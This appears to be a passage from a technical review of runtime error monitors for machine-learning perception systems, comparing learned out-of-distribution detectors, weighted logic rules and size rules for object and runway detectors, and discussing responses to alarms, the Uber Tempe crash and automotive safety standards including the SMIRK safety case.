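Two studies of object detectors support the distinction. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well three OOD methods could identify COCO photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed a person. The AUROC values were 0.525, 0.533 and 0.543, hardly better than guessing. For laser scans, Yatbaz and colleagues measured how far the activations of a new frame lay from those of frames without missed objects. This distance had an AUROC of 0.617, while a small network trained on labelled misses reached 0.679 with the same activations. The object detector's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because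 frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include one with a high score.

### Training a monitor on missed people

Learning from labelled errors helped much more in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. Their method, knowledge-guided failure prediction, uses two small networks to convert YOLOv8's activations and DINO's description of the same photograph into lists of 64 numbers. The monitor then measures how closely the two lists agree:

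agreement = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. During training, the program adjusts the small networks so that the cosine is high when YOLOv8 has found every person and low when it has missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm if the cosine is below 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so an image that confuses both networks should trigger an alarm by default.

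On COCO, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.929. The comparison with the OOD methods is uneven because the monitor was trained on tens of thousands of images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed someone, while the OOD methods received only images without a miss. A fairer comparison is with a simple classifier trained on the same labels but using only DINO. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it found 69.1% in the images this classifier accepted and 84.5% in those the full method accepted. Most of the gain therefore comes from using DINO together with YOLOv8's activations, and only a small part comes from the labels alone.

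The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of picture, with an AUROC of 0.803 compared with 0.689 for the best OOD method. For sketches and handmade figures, OOD methods did slightly better on people found in accepted images. The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall on new kinds of picture as well, but its table gives an average of 34.2%.

The monitor requires running a second large network on every image, and its alarm gives no reason beyond "angle too large".

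### Adding weighted rules to an OOD score

Rules can add a reason to an alarm. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, combined rules with existing OOD detectors for classifiers of traffic signs and faces. These classifiers receive a single cropped picture and draw no bounding boxes. For the 43 German signs in the test, the researchers wrote one rule per class from general knowledge, such as:

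class = stop sign ⇒ colour = red and shape = octagon

Three separate networks recognise the class, colour and shape. An earlier method from the same group, LogicOOD, rejected every picture that broke a rule. That is too strict where rules have exceptions, so the newer method gives each rule a weight, which it learns from familiar data. In a Markov logic network, a combination of class, colour and shape has the probability

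probability = (1 / Z) · exp(sum of the weights of all satisfied rules)

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The stop-sign rule has a weight of about 4.89. Breaking it makes a combination e^4.89 ≈ 133 times less probable than if it were satisfied.

To save computing time, the method leaves out Z and the exponential and uses only the sum of the weights. It multiplies this sum by p, the share of familiar pictures that the OOD detector rates as at least as unusual as the new one:

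score = −(sum of the weights of satisfied rules) · p

A score closer to zero is more suspicious. Only the stop-sign weight is published, so this example assumes all 43 rules have that weight, for a total of 210.3. A picture labelled "stop sign" but recognised as round breaks one rule, which lowers the score to 205.4.

| Picture labelled "stop sign" | Sum of weights | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
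| Octagonal, ordinary activations | 210.3 | 0.50 | −105.1 |
| Round, ordinary activations | 205.4 | 0.50 | −102.7 |
| Octagonal, unusual activations | 210.3 | 0.02 | −4.2 |
| Round, unusual activations | 205.4 | 0.02 | −4.1 |

Here the broken rule changes the score by only 2.3%, and a rise in p from 0.50 to 0.512 would cancel it. Leaving out the exponential doesn't affect the ranking of pictures when the rules are used alone, but it does once the sum is multiplied by p. Adding a rule that all pictures satisfy also increases the total, so each broken rule counts for less. The rules had more influence in the published results than in this example, so the real total is probably lower, which is possible because weights can be negative.

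### Results on traffic signs and faces

The unfamiliar pictures in the tests showed rooms, landscapes, plants, animals, other everyday objects and random noise. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far a picture's activations are from the average activations of each class.

| Monitor | Signs: AUROC | Signs: FPR95 | Faces: AUROC | Faces: FPR95 |
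|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.862 | 93.8% | 0.511 | 91.6% |
| Weighted rules | 0.862 | 93.8% | 0.841 | 41.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.9980 | 0.86% | 0.834 | 43.1% |
| Strict rules and ensemble | 0.9985 | 0.48% | 0.545 | 76.6% |
| Weighted rules and ensemble | 0.9989 | 0.54% | 0.904 | 24.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9923 | 1.85% | 0.951 | 17.8% |
| Weighted rules and Mahalanobis | 0.9971 | 1.20% | 0.960 | 14.2% |

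The sign rules have a respectable AUROC of 0.862 but a very poor FPR95. These figures would both make sense if real signs almost never break a rule. In that case, the AUROC implies that about 72% of the unfamiliar pictures broke one. The other 28% happened to get a class, colour and shape that go together, so they have the same score as a real sign. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, the monitor would have to reject pictures with that score, including nearly all real signs.

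Adding the rules to the ensemble cut its FPR95 on signs by more than a third, from 0.86% to 0.54%, though the ensemble already made few errors. Weighting the rules made no difference on signs, since a German stop sign is always a red octagon. The rules for faces have many exceptions, and adding them as strict rules made the ensemble much worse, while adding weighted rules improved it. Even so, the Mahalanobis method alone beat the ensemble with rules, so choosing a better learned detector helped more than adding rules.

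Rules also can't make up for a poor learned detector. Five of the eight OOD detectors in the study did so badly on faces that combining them with the rules gave a worse result than using the rules alone.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier motivate their method with the example of a blue stop sign, but none of the sources of unfamiliar pictures consists of altered signs. The table shows how well the rules separate signs from bedrooms and noise. Rules about colour and shape are more naturally suited to detecting falsified or damaged signs, where their benefit could be larger or smaller.

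The rules stopped working when the networks for class, colour and shape shared their first layers, a design engineers often use to save computing time. The AUROC of the weighted rules fell from 0.862 to 0.536. The ensemble alone reached 0.9914, and adding the rules lowered this to 0.9888. This is probably because the three outputs then make the same mistake. If the shared layers respond to a picture of a red sofa as they would to a stop sign, the outputs are "stop sign", "red" and "octagon", and no rule is broken.

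### A readable rule that makes no sense

Nobody has a list of rules for faces, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier had a program search for them. It built 702 candidate rules from 14 attributes, such as "young" and "wearing lipstick", and tried them one after another. It kept a rule if adding it raised the AUROC for separating faces from pictures of textures by at least one percentage point. Five rules remained:

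- The person is young.
- Heavy makeup ⇒ grey hair.
- Lipstick ⇒ grey hair.
- Lipstick ⇒ no beard.
- Not male ⇒ no beard.

The two rules about grey hair are absurd as descriptions of people, but they may still be useful to the program because a rule's weight can be negative. Most people with heavy makeup do not have grey hair, so real faces often break a rule linking the two. If that rule has a negative weight, breaking it makes a picture less suspicious. The paper doesn't print the weights of these rules, so a reader can't tell whether breaking them makes a picture more or less suspicious.

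The search also did not favor sensible rules, because it only had to separate faces from textures such as fabric or bark. When the researchers used random noise instead of textures, the resulting rules made the Mahalanobis method worse. When they removed the one-point requirement, the program kept 40 rules that fit the validation pictures too closely and did worse on new pictures.

A reviewer can at least see that the rule "the person is young" could count against every older person, and can then delete it. Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that "not male ⇒ no beard" may be unfair to people who are rare in the training data.

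The study's best results came from training another network to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones and adding the rule "every picture is familiar". With the ensemble, this reduced FPR95 to 0.13% on signs and 8.3% on faces. The rule is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why a picture is unfamiliar, so an alarm from it contains no more information than one from an ordinary learned OOD detector.

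### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues combined readable limits with a learned monitor on an actual object detector, the runway detector whose position check appeared earlier. They used three monitors in sequence:

- The position rule rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the stated ranges.
- The image limits reject it if brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) is extreme compared with the training images.
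- The activation monitor draws boxes around activation values, as BAM does, but learns only from correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

The position rule and the image limits are readable, but neither concerns the bounding box. On the 2,212 test images, the three monitors together achieved a safety gain of 9.7%, about half of the detector's error rate of 20.2%. The availability cost was 31.1%, which Dario and colleagues consider too high for a safety-critical system.

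A monitor that rejects many images will catch some errors by luck. The last column below shows the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random, calculated from the published results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of these that were wrong | Safety gain | Safety gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position rule | 20.5% | 22% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Image limits | 19.1% | 21% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
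| Activation monitor | 10.6% | 38% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 9.7% | 8.2% |

Like the position rule, the image limits barely beat random rejection. Each caught about 100 wrong images, so the small differences could be due to chance. The activation monitor did almost twice as well as random rejection.

Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the separate ones. But monitors that have nothing to do with each other also produce gains that nearly add up. If they catch shares r₁, r₂ and r₃ of the wrong images independently, together they catch

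1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

In the published results, the three monitors reject 22.8%, 20.3% and 19.8% of the wrong images. If they were independent, together they would reject 50.6% of the wrong images, for a safety gain of 10.2%. The same calculation for the correct images gives an availability cost of 32.2%. The measured safety gain of 9.7% and availability cost of 31.1% are close to these values, so the monitors overlap about as much as independent ones would. Three monitors that rejected images at random at the same rates would also look complementary, with a safety gain of 8.6%.

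Checking what each monitor adds to the other two is more useful. The position rule and the activation monitor together leave 72.3% of the images, of which 17.6% are wrong. The image limits then reject another 13.1% of all images, and 17.6% of those are wrong too, so on these data they do no better than rejecting the remaining images at random. When the activation monitor comes last instead, 39% of its additional rejections are wrong images, twice the share among the images that remain.

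The image limits also reject more images than planned. If the limits on each of the four properties cut off 1% of the training images at each end, together they would reject at most 8% of similar images, but they rejected 19.1%. The detector's training images show only 22 runways and the test images show 79 others, so the limits probably fit those 22 too closely. Limits set from a few scenes had the same weakness in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

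### The rule that every image contains one runway

The study's own definition of the operating conditions suggests a readable rule that it did not test. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so a correct output has exactly one box:

number of boxes ≠ 1 ⇒ alarm

This rule can't raise a false alarm on these images. The published figures also give a rough minimum for its safety gain. With a recall of 78.1% and a precision of 86.9%, the detector drew about 0.118 false boxes per image, meaning boxes that matched no runway. An image the detector gets wrong can pass the rule only if its single box is a false one, so at most 11.8% of images are wrong and accepted. The detector is wrong on 20.2% of images, so the rule catches at least 8.4% of all images. That is nearly as much as all three monitors achieve together, without reducing availability.

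(The result is approximate because the figures don't fit together perfectly. With one runway per image, a recall of 78.1% means that 21.9% of the images were wrong, not 20.2%.)

The number overstates the practical gain, because most of these alarms would come from images without any box, and a landing system can already tell when it has no runway position. A pilot or another sensor would have to take over with or without the alarm. But the comparison shows how much of a safety gain can come from images in which the detector has obviously failed, so a study of learned monitors should include a simple rule like this one as a baseline.

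### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues also altered the test images artificially in five ways, at three levels of severity. The position rule can't respond to this, because the aircraft's recorded position stays the same. For the highest severity, the published values give these rejection rates:

| Alteration | Detector wrong | Image limits: wrong images rejected | Image limits: right images rejected | Activation monitor: wrong images rejected | Activation monitor: right images rejected |
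|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The image limits detect altered images very well, but they don't separate the ones the detector gets wrong from the ones it gets right. In heavy fog, the detector is still right on 71% of the images, and the limits reject nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept this because such conditions are rare. Their choice is reasonable if the aircraft can abort the landing, but less so if it has to land in fog.

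The activation monitor performs poorly in heavy noise, where it rejects 46% of the images the detector gets right and only 6% of those it gets wrong. This is probably because the detector finds no runway in most of the noisy images, so the monitor has no box to check. A size rule would fail for the same reason, but the rule that every image contains one runway would catch all of these cases.

A sensible combination would therefore use the image limits to detect extreme conditions and the activation monitor for ordinary ones. The limits should be much wider than in the study, so that they reject noise and heavy blur but accept normal images of a new runway.

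### Size rules and learned rules on the same detectors

None of the runway monitors checks the size or position of the bounding box. The closest comparison of size rules with a learned monitor comes from two studies of abductive fusion, which combines several object detectors that disagree. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* used rules based on human knowledge, and *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* replaced them with learned rules.

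Both studies used simulated aerial images of a city with pedestrians, vehicles, buildings and vegetation. In the newer study, each of six detectors had learned from a single kind of weather, such as snow or dust, and the test images mixed several kinds. The hand-written rules flag a detection if, for example, the area of its box is far from the average for its class, or use a map of the street to check where a pedestrian stands. The learned rules work as follows:

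1. For each detector and class, the program sorts the training detections into three clusters of similar activations.
2. For a new detection, it measures the distance to all 12 cluster centres, three for each of the four classes.
3. A small classifier converts the 12 distances into a probability that the detection is wrong.
4. The rule flags the detection if this probability exceeds a learned threshold.

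Averaged over all detectors and test sets, 74% of the detections that the learned classifiers flagged were wrong, but the classifiers flagged only 19% of all wrong detections.

The fusion program then chooses, for each detector and class, whether to keep or discard the remaining labels. The goal is to label as many objects as possible while limiting the number with two conflicting labels. Suppose one detector labels 100 objects as vehicles, another labels 30 of the same objects as construction, and the limit is ten conflicts. The program must discard either the first detector's vehicle labels or the second's construction labels, unless the error rules have already removed a conflicting label from at least 20 of those 30 objects.

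With either kind of rule, the final result was almost the same:

| Test set | F1 with hand-written rules | F1 with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-A_1 | 0.753 | 0.754 |
| UM_1 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| MM_1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| AM_1 | 0.344 | 0.342 |

But the two sets of rules flagged very different detections. In one test set, the learned rules alone flagged 3,347 detections, the hand-written rules alone flagged 4,921, and both flagged only 405, less than 5% of all flagged detections. The hand-written rules caught boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place, and the learned rules caught unusual activations that no hand-written rule described.

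Using both kinds of rule together slightly lowered F1, when it should have helped. On AM_1, removing every detection that either kind flagged gave 0.330, and removing only those that both flagged gave 0.329. The paper attributes this to the combined filter also discarding too many correct detections. That fits the first result but not the second, because requiring both flags removes fewer detections than either kind does alone.

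The equal F1 scores are weak evidence that the two kinds of rule find errors equally well. A majority vote among the six detectors, without any error rules, had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.63 to 0.64 for the fusion methods, so the final score depends little on what the rules flag. Fusion had a clear advantage only when an attacker changed the labels of three detectors at once. When this attack affected 90% of the objects, the best fusion method had an F1 of 0.42 and the majority vote 0.35.

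The test also left out ghost detections, the errors that size rules are best suited to catch. The researchers used the ground truth to remove them all before scoring, so the only errors left were misclassifications.

A more direct test would keep the ghost detections, set both monitors to the same false alarm rate, and count the errors each one catches that the other misses. Most of what this test requires already exists, because Chen and colleagues tested their size limits on a Faster R-CNN detector for KITTI, and Wu and colleagues built BAM for the same type of detector trained on the same dataset.

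## What a system does after an alarm, and what safety standards ask

A survey by Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors don't examine what the system does after an alarm. But the same alarm can make a car safer or more dangerous, depending on how the car responds.

### A lorry that fills the image

Suppose a lorry 12 m long crosses the road 7 m in front of the KITTI camera. It is 721 × 12 / 7 ≈ 1,236 pixels wide in the image, almost the full 1,242. The detector labels its box "car". The box is too wide for a car, like the frame-wide ghost "car" that Naik and colleagues found. The alarm is right both times, because neither is a car. But a monitor that deletes such boxes would remove the lorry, the nearest obstacle, as well as the ghost.

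*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2016 accident in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. A monitor that deletes oversized boxes could cause the same failure by removing a correct detection of the lorry.

| Response | If the lorry is real | If the box is a ghost |
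|---|---|---|
| Delete the box | The car may hit the lorry | No needless braking |
| Keep it as an obstacle of unknown class | The car brakes | Needless braking |
| Lower its confidence | The box may drop below the threshold and vanish | The box may vanish |
| Check another sensor | A laser scanner confirms the obstacle | The scanner finds empty road, so the box can go |
| Slow down | The car gains time for more checks | A short delay |
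| Hand over to a person | Works if the person is watching and has time | The person drives on |
| Only log the case | The car acts on the box as usual | Needless braking, but engineers can study the error later |

Lowering a box's confidence can have the same result as deleting it. For example, if the monitor halves a confidence of 0.9 to 0.45 and the system ignores boxes below 0.5, the system will ignore that box.

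Changing the label is safer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest replacing "car" or "truck" with the broader class "vehicle" when a network can't distinguish between them. The lorry then remains an obstacle, and the width limit for cars no longer applies to it.

Other machines often switch to a simpler control program when a component becomes unreliable. Ferreira and colleagues note that this is difficult for a car, because a program that doesn't use machine learning can rarely locate other road users. The usual fallbacks are a human driver, who may react too slowly, and emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a motorway. Aslam and colleagues add that a fully automated car may have no driver to hand over to.

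### The cost of a collision and the cost of braking

Let p be the probability that a solid object is really there when the alarm sounds. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing if the object is real. The average costs are then:

ignoring the box: p · (cost of a collision)

braking: (1 − p) · (cost of needless braking)

Braking is the better choice if

p > cost of needless braking / (cost of needless braking + cost of a collision)

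If a collision is 100 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%.

Monitor precision gives only a minimum for p, the probability that a flagged box contains a real object, because it counts a lorry labelled "car" as a justified alarm. In the best published example from Naik and colleagues, 92% of the person boxes that broke a rule were errors, so the other 8% contained real people. Some of the wrong boxes probably contained people too, for instance a box drawn around two people at once. If missing a real person is 100 times as bad as keeping a false box, deleting the flagged boxes would be a mistake, even though most of the alarms are justified.

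Needless braking can also hurt people, because the car behind may not stop in time. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the count doesn't show how many followed needless braking.

The distance to the suspect box affects whether the car has time to check an alarm before braking hard. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², and about 48 m if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s². If the box is 60 m away, the car can start braking gently and check the next few frames. If the box is 15 m away, the car travels 1.4 m while waiting for one more frame and can no longer stop in time. A monitor can estimate this distance from the bottom edge of the box, using the same ground geometry as the size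 rule.

The response to an alarm also determines how strict the limit can be. A quantile rule that flags 2% of correct boxes is acceptable if each alarm only saves an image for later study. If each alarm deletes the box, the rule removes one in 50 correctly detected objects. Deletion therefore needs either much wider limits than logging does or confirmation from another sensor.

### What an alarm could have changed in Tempe

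The software in the Uber car predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. It assumed that an unknown object, which it called "other", would stay where it was. Because it discarded the earlier positions at every change of class, its prediction kept starting again, as the NTSB's timeline shows:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
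|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
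| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her outside the car's path.

A tolerant class-consistency rule, requiring three changes within two seconds, would still have raised an alarm at about 3.8 seconds, when the car was about 72 m away. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up the braking gradually, so the car needed about 42 m to stop. The alarm would therefore have come early enough for the car to stop, as would an alarm at 2.6 seconds, when the car was about 48 m away.

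But an alarm about an unstable class doesn't predict where the object is going. Treating the woman as an unknown obstacle would not have helped, since the software had already done so several times and assumed each time she was standing still. Keeping a doubtful box as "unknown" is safe only if the system accounts for the possibility that unknown objects may move.

A better response would have been to keep her earlier positions. To detect a change of class, a class-consistency rule must link the boxes before and after the change, so the monitor would already have had the track that the path prediction lacked. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the class changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That version could also predict that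 people would cross outside a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show how much the tracking history contributed.

The class-consistency rule could not have corrected the car's response to an emergency. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. The car travelled about 19 m in that second. If a collision was unavoidable by the end of it, the software was designed to slow the car gradually rather than brake as hard as possible. The software gave the operator no warning when the suppression began, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down until about one second before impact.

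Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software controlled the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

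After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph allowed before the crash.

### A monitor that restores missed obstacles

*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that uses LiDAR data to correct the list of objects. It starts from a readable rule that anything standing clearly above the road is an obstacle, unless it is high enough for the car to pass underneath.

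The program first finds the road. It starts with the lowest row of laser points and moves upwards, treating the surface as road as long as it rises by less than 5 degrees from one point to the next. It then gives every point a score from 0 for road or overhead branches to 1 for a clear obstacle. Points above 0.9 always count as obstacles. For points between 0.5 and 0.9, the program also uses two neural networks, one on the laser data and the other on the camera image. The networks can add these doubtful points to the obstacles but can't remove clear ones, so the lorry stays on the list even if they don't recognise it.

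The researchers tested the monitor with PointPillars, which detects objects in laser scans, on recorded drives from the Lyft dataset. They counted only objects on the road up to 36 m ahead and 8.5 m to either side.

| PointPillars' confidence threshold | Missed objects, alone | Missed objects, with monitor | Ghosts, alone | Ghosts, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 224 | 179 |
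| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 9 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 0 | 58 |

All four remaining misses were heavily hidden vehicles behind another vehicle that the monitor had found. At a threshold of 0.1, the monitor also removed some of the detector's ghost detections, because the laser scan showed free road there. Deleting a box on this basis is sound because the scan measured the empty space.

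The number of missed objects depends heavily on the detector's threshold without the monitor, but not at all with it. In one scene without the monitor, raising the threshold by 0.1 made PointPillars miss a truck directly ahead.

The height rule alone missed 15 objects and reported 41 ghosts. Making it more sensitive reduced the misses to 4 but increased the ghosts to 539. When the two networks judged the doubtful points, the monitor also missed 4 objects but reported only 59 ghosts. The readable rule therefore accounted for most of the monitor's performance, and the networks made a sensitive setting usable by reducing the number of ghosts.

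Many of the ghosts were real things that the annotators had not labelled as obstacles, such as low branches, roadside bushes and spray behind a car. Buerkle and colleagues give a false alarm rate below 2%, but this is the share of reported obstacles that were ghosts, not the number of times per hour a car would brake needlessly. The test also counted an object as found if a marked cell touched it, which is enough for braking but not for steering around the object.

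### A monitor that compares camera and LiDAR

Aslam and colleagues started from a written safety requirement that, within a zone around the car, the system must detect every object consistently with at least two kinds of sensor. The zone depends on the car's speed and steering angle. Their monitor compares the camera's list of objects with the LiDAR's and raises an alarm if an object in the zone has no match of similar class, distance, width and height.

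They tested it on a model car one eighth of full size, with a wooden dummy as the pedestrian:

- The dummy stood outside the zone and only the LiDAR detected it. The monitor raised no alarm.
- The dummy stood inside the zone and only the LiDAR detected it. The monitor raised an alarm.
- A traffic light stood inside the zone and both sensors detected it. The monitor raised no alarm.

All three results were as intended, but three static scenes aren't enough to estimate an error rate. The two sources were also not fully independent, because both used the same type of detector and the distances in both lists came from the LiDAR. If both detectors miss an object, the lists agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

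When the lists disagree, the monitor can't tell which is right. Aslam and colleagues plan to have the car reduce its functions step by step after an alarm, but leave the design of that response to future work. In the lorry example, the camera might report a car and the LiDAR a truck. The right response would be to keep the obstacle and treat only its label as unreliable. For that, the alarm must include the property that failed to match.

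### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a detector labels a lorry as a car.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the process in ISO 21448 roughly as follows:

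1. Engineers write the requirements and analyse the risks.
2. For each unacceptable risk, they look for the conditions that trigger it, such as low sun.
3. They test the hazardous situations they know of and search for ones they don't.
4. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process.

Adding a monitor is one such change. Under the standard, the developer decides what evidence to collect and argues that it is sufficient. Aslam and colleagues point out the deeper difficulty that both standards assume a complete list of requirements, which a detector that learns from examples doesn't have.

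Newer documents address machine learning or autonomy more directly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in its guidance on machine learning, expects developers to define the operational design domain and monitor whether the system stays within it. The position check in the runway study by Dario and colleagues is a monitor of this kind. These documents don't set a maximum height for a pedestrian box or an acceptable number of false alarms, so the developer has to derive such limits from the hazards.

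### SMIRK, a worked safety case

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the detector YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a learned OOD detector and a Rule Engine check the detection before the car brakes. The Rule Engine applies simple physical rules, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly.

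The researchers rated two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it. This is why SMIRK doesn't brake when a check fails, which has the same effect as deleting the detected box. The same response would be much harder to defend in a car without a driver, because nobody could brake if the deleted box contained a real pedestrian.

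The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. It restores familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the error exceeds 0.004. The researchers tested this on 158,066 images with objects up to 80 m away. Without the check, YOLOv5 drew 330 wrong boxes. Roughly half were around pyramids detected as people, and the rest were badly placed boxes around children. The check rejected all the pyramids and reduced the total to 23, but it also increased the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

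SMIRK still met its targets. The targets allowed at most one wrong box per 1,000 images, and the check reduced the rate from 2.1 to 0.15. They also allowed the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and the miss rate rose from 0.18% to 3.2% with the check. The safety case therefore accepts many more missed pedestrians in exchange for fewer wrong boxes, and readers can see the figures and dispute that choice.

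The test images contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. In the published figures, the road worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, the child for 203 and the woman for 13. The training images had shown only adults in casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably treated the work clothes as unfamiliar. The car should brake for a person working on the road, but nobody could have predicted this failure by reading the limit of 0.004.

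In complete simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenes with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a geometric shape. Only four of the scenes included the road worker, too few to reveal a fault that affected about 4% of the correct detections of him.

The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, so the researchers switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. This exception is a readable rule, so a reviewer can see where the check doesn't apply and ask what protects the car there.

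### Tracing a rule to a requirement

The rule about flying pedestrians is easy to trace. SMIRK must brake only for pedestrians, and a detection in mid-air is unlikely to be one, so the Rule Engine rejects it. A reviewer can test the rule by moving a bounding box off the ground. Without any data, they can also think of exceptions, such as a person on a footbridge or on the back of a lorry, and check whether these can occur in SMIRK's operational design domain, which is a rural road in daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

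The autoencoder also traces to a requirement that SMIRK must reject input unlike its training data. But a reviewer can judge the autoencoder's limit only by running it on images, and the result depends on which images the testers chose.

Tracing every rule to a requirement doesn't show that the rules cover every hazard. The rule about flying pedestrians wouldn't flag a pyramid standing on the road, or a road sign that the detector mistakes for a person. The test tables report the autoencoder's effect but not the Rule Engine's. Every object in the test scenes moved along the ground, so the rule about flying probably had nothing to flag.

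To assess coverage, an engineer has to start from the detector's failures instead of the rules. They can collect the errors that would lead to a missed pedestrian or needless braking, and count how many break at least one rule. Only new data can reveal errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. ISO 21448 calls for collecting such data in the search for unknown hazardous situations, and SMIRK's road worker shows why that search should include people who look different from those in the training images.
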